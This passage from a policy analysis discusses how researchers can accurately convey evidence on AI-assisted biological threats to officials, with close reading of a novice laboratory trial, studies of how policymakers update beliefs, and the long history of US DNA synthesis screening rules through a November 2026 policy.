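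The laboratory trial tested novices, so it provides no evidence about the other two groups. Anthropic's five cases involved trained scientists but did not measure uplift. A phrase like "malicious actors" hides this difference, so evidence about undergraduates can end up supporting a measure aimed at a foreign weapons programme. The broad phrase is reasonable when the proposal is equally broad. For example, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), RAND's August 2026 report considered everyone from lone attackers to state-backed groups and recommended nine different kinds of defence.

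### Which interest is at stake

The CSIS paper on AI-enabled bioterrorism presents it as a national security problem, describing the difficulty of building weapons of mass destruction as "one of the greatest gifts to U.S. national security". It opens with a quotation from the Trump administration's AI plan and later credits the first Trump administration with recognising the danger in its 2018 biodefence strategy. A Republican official can therefore accept the paper's recommendations as a continuation of Republican policy. The security argument also interests departments with large budgets and access to intelligence. However, this framing can lead officials to look for a foreign enemy when the evidence is about amateurs, and it may move the discussion into classified meetings that most biologists can't attend.

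A researcher who stresses public health can point out that disease surveillance and vaccines are useful even without an attack. But arguments about the COVID-19 pandemic have made biology a divisive subject. Yong-Bee Lim of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in a paper for the roundtable that the life sciences now face heavy scrutiny and "what feels like a polarized world". RAND combined health with security by describing preparedness as a form of deterrence. An attacker has less to gain if the country can contain an outbreak quickly.

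Economic competitiveness is the hardest interest to connect with a warning. Lim found that people often discuss AI as an arms race or an economic gold rush, and biology as an engine of growth. To someone who thinks in those terms, a safety rule is mainly a cost. CSIS addresses this concern by proposing a screening system that would reduce industry's compliance burden.

None of these documents tests which interest persuades officials best, so researchers have to judge that from what each office does. They can give different offices different reasons to care about a result, but they must report the same result to each. They can check this by asking whether they would defend the same factual claims in front of a different office.

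### A presidential order about the word "AI"

The name of the technology now carries political meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where it applies.

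The order has no penalties, puts no duty on private parties, and leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged. But on 8 October, Trump wrote on social media that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". A researcher's choice of words could therefore look like a declaration of loyalty or opposition, whatever the researcher intended.

The new term can also make an accurate finding misleading. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Under the order, "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in federal law, which includes ordinary software. The sentence "super intelligence did not help novices complete the tasks" would be correct in an agency document but badly misleading almost anywhere else.

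Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their wording carefully in proposals and filings to agencies, and suggests they may want to keep the original terms when citing existing laws. Researchers could follow the same advice by using the order's term once, explaining what it means, and then naming the models they tested. Specific names like "Claude Opus 4 and o3" are more informative than either general term, and neither party objects to them.

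The meaning may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress can change the definition in law. If it did, the new wording could determine whether the laws on AI cover a finding about a small biological design tool.

### Present ability, a trend or a worst case

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. CSIS repeated the phrase in its summary. Strictly, it means that the models could not yet do this but that OpenAI expected them to soon, though a hurried reader may think they already could.

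Predictions about AI-enabled biological attacks are easier to judge if they include a date. Amodei warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities might be possible in as little as two or three years, CSIS reports, and Anthropic gave a similar timeline in 2025. Both statements were about what could happen, so the second does not prove the first wrong. But an official who remembers the first may think the deadline keeps moving. Amodei could have reduced that risk by saying which test results he expected and by when.

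Trends can also slow down. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists notes that the price of synthetic DNA fell from about $10 per base pair in 2000 to less than 10 cents, but has largely levelled off. If a researcher gives only the two prices, an official may assume that the fall will continue.

A worst case describes what the most capable or luckiest person might do. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company had decided in advance that a score of 80% would mean the model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91%, but the average was below 80%. The best score matters because an attack might need only one capable person. However, an AI company's employee may be much better than most people at getting answers from its model, and when enough people take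 a test, someone may score unusually high by chance. CSIS reported both figures. A reader who saw only the 91% would think the model had reached the company's threshold.

Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This usefully distinguishes the pace of progress from what AI can do now. But a listener could take it to mean either that a few dangerous thresholds have already been crossed or that the worst ones have not. If an official will act on such a statement, the researcher should list the thresholds.

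### One trial written three ways

The randomised laboratory trial is a good example because its main result is simple and people can still describe it very differently. Here is the result as a null finding:

> Access to AI chatbots did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus.

The trial found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.759), which means that chance could easily explain the difference it observed. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Reporting that chatbots did "not significantly" help is accurate, but most readers would conclude that they don't help, because in ordinary English the phrase means "not by much".

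The second version gives an estimate and its interval:

> Novices with chatbots completed the tasks 0.79 times as often as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

A statistician would see that the trial settled little. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without chatbots, the interval allows for a success rate of anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 17% with them. Other readers may notice only the estimate of 0.79 and conclude that chatbots made novices less likely to succeed, which the data don't establish.

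The researcher also has to choose which estimate to report. Hong and colleagues gave their planned result, 0.79, and a later estimate of 1.42 for a single typical task. Someone could quote the first to play down the danger or the second to raise the alarm. The fair approach is to give the planned result first and label the later estimate as exploratory.

The third version is a dated measurement:

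In summer 2025, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 who had that year's chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect from the chatbots. It did not test later models.

A reader of this version will probably conclude that the 2025 chatbots did not give novices the skills of a virologist, that a smaller benefit remains possible and that someone should test newer models, all of which the data support. This version is longer, and an official might dismiss it as out of date, so the researcher should be ready to explain what has changed since the trial. Adding that newer models are therefore dangerous would go too far, because the trial did not test them.

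In their published abstract, Hong and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had not greatly raised the number of novices who finished complex procedures, but they also linked the chatbots to "a modest performance benefit". A company could cite the first point and a campaigner the second, and both would be citing the trial correctly.

The date of a finding can quickly get lost. For the June 2025 roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wrote that a RAND exercise in 2023–24 had found that "today's LLMs" did not significantly improve plans for an attack. RAND had published its results almost 18 months earlier, and companies had released much better models since. Chaudhry warned that the situation was changing, but an official who copied only the sentence about RAND's finding into a memo would have presented an old result as a current one.

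### Experiments on how officials use evidence

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how people change their minds when they see new research. Its 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, 40% were practitioners such as aid-agency staff, and 39% were researchers.

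Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as free school meals, would increase school enrolment. They assigned a probability to each range of possible effects, which also showed how certain they were. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one result was better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

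The change in a person's estimate can be written as:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the study has a *k* of 0, and someone who adopts its result completely has a *k* of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for updating beliefs, *k* depends on how uncertain the person and the study are:

*k* = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

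If the study and the person's own estimate are equally uncertain, *k* is one half. If the study's interval is twice as wide as the person's own range, its variance is four times as large and *k* falls to one fifth. A good reasoner therefore gives much less weight to an imprecise study.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. In the main comparison, *k* was about 0.17 higher when the results were better than expected. When Vivalt and Coville counted only values of *k* between 0 and 1, the difference fell to about 0.08 and was no longer significant. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the intervals, but this was significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six new studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to be about 9% more effective than Bayes' rule implies, and would be too confident,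 with a 95% range that is 31% too narrow.

The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. The two groups' biases did not differ significantly, so scientists should not assume that only officials make these mistakes.

One result especially useful for writing summaries is that people responded more appropriately to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than the equivalent confidence interval. This suggests that an interval such as "0.24 to 2.62" may mean little to many officials, and that numbers of people might work better. But "153 people" alone would make the laboratory trial seem more precise than it was, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The summary should include both numbers.

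American officials may not give a randomised trial more weight than an observational study. Nakajima (2021) showed state and local education officials descriptions of different studies. The officials preferred larger studies and those from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research. A researcher who relies on a randomised trial should explain in a sentence why random assignment makes the comparison fair.

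Both of these studies measured opinions. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) also measured what officials did. In its first experiment, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. They changed their estimates more after seeing larger studies, though apparently less than Bayes' rule would require, and about a quarter did not change them. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news, but their test for this was not very precise.

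The second experiment included 1,818 mayors at a convention. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, the increase across everyone invited was about 4 points.

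This experiment is rare evidence that telling political leaders about research can change policy, but it applies only partly to AI and biology. A mayor can send reminder letters cheaply and without anyone's approval. The mayors also learned that a remedy worked, whereas a trial of chatbots can only show a possible problem. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research, and that the mayors might have responded differently to a less trusted organiser. Researchers still have a reason to present a finding with an inexpensive action that the official has the power to take.

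Vivalt and Coville's participants were more like congressional staff, because many advised more senior people. But good news about a biological threat is hard to define, since a null result might please an official who opposes regulation and disappoint one whose budget depends on the threat. None of these experiments covered AI or biological risk. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning staffers one of the three versions of the trial and asking what they would advise.

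### Why screening is easier to request than limits on models

The roundtable's participants thought the most practical defences at present lay outside the models, and several pointed to DNA synthesis screening. The open letter of June 2026 showed how varied the supporters of screening are. The evidence that screening has wider support than limits on models comes from signatories and sponsors, not from a survey comparing the two.

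As the letter pointed out, an official can support screening without taking a position on AI. Screening applies at a physical step, when someone orders DNA, and works the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot or a textbook. It also puts duties on fairly few companies, some of which already screen. CSIS includes screening in a policy it calls "high-return, low-cost."

Limits on models raise more objections. Vice President J.D. Vance has argued that heavy regulation crushes start-ups and strengthens the large companies that can afford to comply. The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges little direct evidence about open-weight AI. It also points out that developers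 can't recall a model after releasing it. A government that wants to restrict one therefore has to act before release, when nobody has yet seen it cause harm. Even if one company holds a model back, another may publish something similar.

Some opponents of AI regulation make an exception for biology. CSIS notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and usually a critic of such regulation, has acknowledged that the risk from biological weapons deserves special attention. A request that covers only dangerous biological abilities may therefore win support from people who would oppose a general AI law. Rules about biological data could slow research into new medicines, an objection similar to the one raised against rules about models. Owens reports that Guerra's answer is to give legitimate scientists tiered access to the riskiest datasets.

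Screening also has drawbacks. Sellers have to pay people to review suspicious orders, which may be harder for small sellers than large ones, and honest customers have to wait during the review. CSIS warns that a system based on lists of known dangers, such as the 63 agents and toxins on the federal select agent list, would probably not recognise a new design. Better software might, but someone has to develop it and keep it up to date. Screening also can't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA.

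An official needs much stronger evidence for an expensive measure than for a cheap one. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage. A measure that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A restriction that costs the economy $10 billion a year would have to reduce it by more than 10 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities. A researcher who requests the expensive measure will therefore be tempted to claim more than the data support.

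Researchers should request the policy that best fits the finding, which may not be the most popular one. If a study shows that chatbots give novices better advice, the direct responses are more testing and better safeguards on chatbots. Screening might also reduce the danger, but a researcher who proposes it should explain how it connects to the finding.

### The costs of overstating and understating

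BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological attacks in American cities, has repeatedly raised false alarms, often because its equipment detected naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. A faulty detector is different from a researcher's exaggerated claim, so this is only indirect evidence of how officials respond to such claims, but an official who has acted on one false alarm has reason to hesitate at the next.

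Overstatement also makes a good finding easy to attack. If a researcher had told a senator in early 2025 that chatbots already let anyone make a virus, an opponent could later have quoted the laboratory trial's 5.2% against 6.6% to discredit the whole warning, including the parts that were true. If the senator had defended the claim in public, he or she would have shared the embarrassment. Lim warns that excitement about new technologies can produce cycles of feast and famine, and argues instead for steady work on disease surveillance and AI safety.

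Understatement is harder to notice than overstatement because it doesn't alarm anyone. If officials hear that a trial "found no effect", they may stop paying for tests just as the models improve. Researchers can also understate a finding by adding so many qualifications that an official sees no reason to act. The roundtable report warns against confidently assuming either that impressive answers translate into real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

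Exaggerating a finding and understating it harm different people. A researcher who exaggerates loses credibility, and more careful colleagues may lose it too. If a researcher understates a real danger, the public may suffer, and nobody may ever trace the harm to the summary. Exaggerating is safer, as some people conclude, only while officials still believe the warnings. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by stating which models they tested, when and with which participants, and what result would change their minds. A new trial can then update the advice without making the earlier statement false.

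## Timing, and the long case of DNA synthesis screening

An official who understands a finding and wants to use it may be unable to because the bill has passed or the budget has gone to Congress. Research, model releases and government decisions follow different timetables. Scientists need months to run a trial and several more to analyse and publish the results. AI companies can release a better model within weeks. Government may leave a question open for ten years and then, after a crisis, settle it in days.

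### How far the laboratory trial fell behind

The laboratory trial of novices ended in August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. The gap was 171 to 201 days, depending on when in August the trial ended. In that time, six models set new records on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. The index combines many benchmark results into a single score. On average, there was a new record every 29 to 34 days.

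The models were a few months old when participants used them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the main models in the trial, in May 2025, about nine months before the results came out.

The six records show how hard it would be to keep such a trial up to date. The laboratory work took eight weeks, so even if a team had started a new trial on the day of each record, another model would usually have surpassed the one it was testing before the participants finished. The records don't show that newer models would have changed the results, because Epoch's index measures general ability, and high benchmark scores had not translated into laboratory success in the trial.

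Explaining the results took even longer. SecureBio and RAND's analysis of why the chatbot users failed came out in November 2026, 15 months after the trial ended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a reading list for security professionals, recommended it alongside an article about the White House's new DNA rules.

Policy research has the same problem. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins wrote that, as of March 2026, the government had not yet issued its replacement screening framework. Their article appeared on 8 October, and the White House issued the framework four weeks later.

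### Three ways to shorten the delay

Once the laboratory work is over, researchers could give officials the basic counts, marked as provisional, and publish the full analysis later. In this trial, that might have saved about five months. However, people may remember the provisional version even if the final version differs. Casagrande's preliminary account of RAND's work, for example, was more alarming than RAND's final report.

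Releasing results while a trial is still running is riskier. Even if chatbots have no effect, a team that tests its accumulating data at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" effect at least once. Medical researchers set stricter thresholds for early analyses to reduce this risk. Stricter thresholds would not have helped much here, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Halfway through, the team might have had four or five successes to compare, and one more success in either group could have reversed the apparent result.

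A standing evaluation applies the same tests to each new model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes one, the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biosecurity benchmarks into a single score. Researchers can score a new model without recruiting participants, and officials can follow the trend. But some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions, so a falling score may reflect better safeguards rather than weaker abilities. Someone also has to check the scores against occasional laboratory trials and replace questions once models can answer nearly all of them.

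Early access lets evaluators test a model before the public can use it, when officials and the developer still have time to act. But SecureBio points out that access varies between companies, that companies often decide what the tests will cover, and that nothing requires them to act on the results. It proposes that the government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and offer legal protection to developers that submit models for testing and fix the problems found. If the tests were weak, that protection could shield the developer of a dangerous model. A few weeks of early access would be too short for a trial like Active Site's, so it can supplement such trials but can't replace them.

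### The 2006 report and the voluntary guidance

The history of DNA synthesis screening shows how slowly government can act on expert advice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) gives the fullest account. Gerald Epstein took part in some of this history by co-writing a report on the policy options in 2007.

In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them described the work as a warning about what terrorists could do. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, after scientists had helped make it as safe as possible.

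That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert committee that advises the federal government, published a report on synthetic pathogens. It recommended that the government develop and require common screening standards, and tie federal funding to the use of companies that met them.

The government set up a working group in June 2007 in response to the report. This is one of the clearest links between expert advice and official action in this history, but the group did not adopt the board's main proposal. It preferred voluntary guidance because officials could revise it more easily than a law as the science changed, and would not need to create a regulator.

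The health department published draft guidance in November 2009 and gave the public 60 days to comment. Some critics called the draft's 200-base-pair minimum for screening arbitrary. The department agreed, and the final guidance of October 2010 recommended screening all orders of double-stranded DNA.

Others wanted the department to cover more kinds of dangerous sequences. It declined, partly because nobody had an objective way to identify them, and referred to an ongoing National Academies study of the question. The Academies reported in August 2010 that scientists could not yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Officials used research to justify a narrower policy, which was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time.

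### Thirteen years of voluntary screening

In October 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, reported that most companies were following the guidance. They argued that making it a condition of federal research funding would give companies a strong incentive to comply. Federal officials met with them to discuss the report but did not begin a serious review of the guidance until 2018.

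In January of that year, a Canadian team had described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues write that the result led the government and the industry to consider stronger screening. The review soon lapsed, though, and the health department restarted it in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 25 questions for the public. Many respondents wanted the guidance to cover more products and more organisms. The April 2022 draft did both, which is fairly good evidence that the consultation influenced it.

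The department issued its final guidance in October 2023, eight years after the Venter Institute's report. The guidance was still voluntary, though it covered both DNA and RNA, along with benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

### Two presidents and a missed deadline

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required agencies to fund life-sciences research only if the researchers bought DNA from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. The advisory board had proposed a similar condition almost 17 years earlier.

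Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Mehta and Hopkins name a study that the order cited. The order did identify the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk. RAND reportedly helped write the order, so research may have reached the drafters through people instead of citations.

OSTP published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, and the revision limited coverage to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues attribute the change to feedback from outside government and cite a paper arguing for the narrower definition. That paper came out in 2025, so officials had apparently heard the argument before a journal published it.

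Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, along with many other Biden policies. The agencies responsible had not yet finished the technical standards or the testing of screening systems. The framework remained in place for the time being, and its funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which dealt mainly with dangerous pathogen research. The order gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. It also requested, by November, a strategy for research conducted without federal funding.

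Outside groups sent in proposals. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists from industry, universities and government, recommended an enforceable system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), urged Congress to put the funding requirement into law. It warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could otherwise weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening.

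OSTP missed the deadline, and people disagreed about which rules still applied. ASPR announced only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues considered it rescinded and found academic researchers confused about whether the 2023 guidance remained in effect. As late as 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's stricter second stage would begin on 13 October.

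New evidence kept appearing while the policy was not in place. Microsoft's study of redesigned toxins came out in October 2025. Esvelt and his colleagues published their test of DNA sellers in a scientific journal in 2026, about two years after he first described it in public. The industry's main consortium, to which 12 of the companies in the test belonged, had called the test misleading. It argued that sellers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened the orders correctly. The objection is reasonable, because a seller might be more suspicious of an unknown customer.

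The best-documented use of research in this period is in Sen. Jon Ossoff's June 2026 letter. But Ossoff was questioning the policymakers from outside, and his letter doesn't show which studies OSTP itself was using.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its new screening policy on 5 November 2026, 549 days after the order that had set a 90-day deadline. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

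The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST will test both the suppliers and the software. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board's report.

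It is hard to tell which research shaped the policy. The Congressional Research Service writes that the policy takes account of AI's growing role in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes no study from the policy, but notes that its preamble makes a commercial argument, that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. That argument has some merit. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) reports that screening still costs an estimated $15 per order while the price of making DNA has fallen, so a seller saves a growing share of its costs by not screening.

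The policy leaves several gaps:

- It does not cover buyers without federal funding. Cerles and colleagues estimate that they account for 25% of American research on human pathogens.
- It does not apply to benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace them or buy them back, but they don't have to.
- It does not necessarily put duties on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.
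- It does not guarantee NIST the money to do its part.
- It does not bind a future president, who could revise or withdraw it.

The policy only encourages screening for buyers without federal funding, telling agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". Suppliers that serve both groups may screen every customer because running two systems would be inconvenient, but suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to screen.

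Specialists mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that synthesis is only one way to obtain or alter DNA, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

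### Where the bills stand

Only Congress can require all American suppliers to screen. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would make the Commerce Department require all providers to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a programme for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would review which agencies have authority over biosecurity.

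Cotton announced the bill as a way to stop "bad actors" and ensure American leadership. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as an attempt to align the law with Trump's May 2025 order. The most visible influence on the bill is therefore that order, though research may have influenced the order.

The House has a separate bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that it was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 12 November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

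Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so members would have to reintroduce them. Three earlier screening bills failed to advance. The new policy might help by giving Congress a tested model to copy, or it might persuade members that the problem is already solved.

### Whether there was a policy window

Mehta and Hopkins argue that screening is in one of Kingdon's policy windows. They count three federal actions on screening in the 12 years from 2006 to 2018, and 18 in the four years since 2022. The annual rate rose eighteenfold, from 0.25 to 4.5, but the increase looks smaller when the actions are sorted by type.

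| Type of action | 2006–2018 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | 0 | 3 |
| Guidance or frameworks | 1 | 1 |
| Bills | 0 | 5 |
| Letters from members of Congress | 0 | 2 |
| Reports, strategies and announcements | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 18 |

Most of the 18 actions imposed no duty on anyone. None of the five bills became law, and two were the same proposal, introduced in successive Congresses. The 2025 executive order set aside the framework that the 2023 order had produced. Only that framework set requirements for people who buy DNA.

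The count also leaves out 2019 to 2021, when the health department reopened its guidance. It includes the department's 2010 guidance but not the 2023 version. Older letters and minor reports may be harder to find, which would exaggerate the increase.

A stricter count could include only guidance, frameworks and presidential orders that directly addressed how people buy or sell DNA. There was one such action from 2006 to 2018 and four from 2022 to early 2026: the 2023 guidance, the 2023 and 2025 orders, and the 2024 framework. The rate still rises, from one in 12 years to about one a year, but with so few cases, a single decision makes a large difference.

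Mehta and Hopkins argued that conditions favoured action, and the White House acted within weeks of their article, which is consistent with their claim of a policy window. But policy windows are supposed to be brief, and officials had been working on screening for more than four years without producing a law. The evidence fits a window for presidential action better than one for legislation. The argument will look stronger if Congress passes a bill in 2027.

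### Whether shocks do more than studies

SecureBio argues that policymakers often respond to AI risks only after a single release, demonstration or security failure surprises them. Its main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Cybersecurity experts had warned for years that models were approaching this level, but according to SecureBio, the danger moved to the top of Washington's AI agenda because of Mythos.

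Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos so they could find and repair exposed systems. SecureBio considers this a success, but one that depended on a single company's decision. Two months later, Anthropic released another model, Fable, to the public, and officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

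The episode suggests that a shock can make officials act quickly without giving them a good way to decide what to do. SecureBio fears that they would improvise again if a model reached a dangerous level in biology. It wants the government to prepare by supporting independent evaluators, standard tests and a national system for verifying users before they get access to models' advanced biological abilities. SecureBio develops such tests and would probably benefit if governments adopted them, which is a reason to compare its tests with others. But the argument for preparing does not depend on whose tests the government uses.

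The comparison with cybersecurity has limits. An AI system can find a software flaw and exploit it immediately, whereas someone using AI to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Defenders can often repair software within days or weeks, but developing a vaccine takes much longer. SecureBio also expects biological danger to increase gradually, without a clear threshold. If so, there may be no single release that alarms everyone before an attack, and officials who wait for one could act too late.

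The screening history gives some support to the idea that shocks influence policy more than studies do. The Venter Institute's careful report led to meetings in 2015. The horsepox experiment, in which scientists did something many had considered infeasible, was followed by a review. But the horsepox result was also a published study, so the two categories overlap. The review also lapsed, so even an alarming demonstration did not guarantee a decision.

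Laws written in response to a shock can be badly drafted. In 2004, as part of the intelligence reforms that followed the 11 September attacks, Congress made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without authorisation. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

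The history of screening is the best argument for having proposals ready. The board's idea of a funding condition already existed when Biden wanted to act on AI in 2023 and when Trump wanted to replace Biden's policy, so neither administration had to invent it. This is a single case, and many ready proposals are never used, but an official with 90 days to write a policy will probably start from something that already exists.

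Some groups are now preparing for the next opportunity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes a strategy that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio published in June 2026. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain.

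The targets let an official check later whether a policy has worked. They are also ambitious, given that only 15% of the world's suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, according to an estimate cited by Cerles and colleagues. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because the largest companies generally screen theirs.

### Openings with known dates

Many decisions, unlike shocks, come at predictable times. The Super Intelligence Force's report, for example, is due on about 1 February 2027, at the end of its 120 days. The president's list of those the force will consult, quoted by Crowell & Moring, includes consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but does not mention universities. An academic researcher might therefore do better to submit a finding with a public-interest group, or send it to the president's science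 advisers, whom the force has asked to look at biosecurity. Either way, the finding should arrive well before January, while the staff are still drafting.

The president's budget is legally due by the first Monday in February, which in 2027 is also 1 February, although presidents often miss the date. By then, most of the decisions in it will be months old. The White House sent agencies a memorandum on its research priorities for fiscal 2027 in September 2025, more than a year before that fiscal year began. ARI (2026) cited the memorandum in a short brief on gene synthesis screening. On the same schedule, agencies would receive their priorities for fiscal 2029 in about September 2027, so a researcher who wants more money for NIST's screening tests should talk to officials by the summer of 2027. Congress can still change the amounts when it writes the spending bills.

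Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, usually in December. Members often attach proposals that would be unlikely to pass alone, and Congress created the biotechnology commission this way. The armed services committees usually write their versions in spring or early summer, so a finding that arrives in November is probably too late for that year's bill. A screening requirement for private companies would also need support from the committees responsible for commerce and health, which could object to its inclusion.

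Researchers without contacts in Washington can take part in consultations. NIST has to write standards for screening software and suppliers under the new policy, and it may ask for comments on the drafts. Earlier consultations changed the scope of screening and the definition of a dangerous sequence. A technical specialist can influence details like these more easily than the decision to have a policy. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, so the first review is due by November 2030.

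Europe may decide sooner. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Until then, European legislators can amend the text, including the parts that American policy leaves out.
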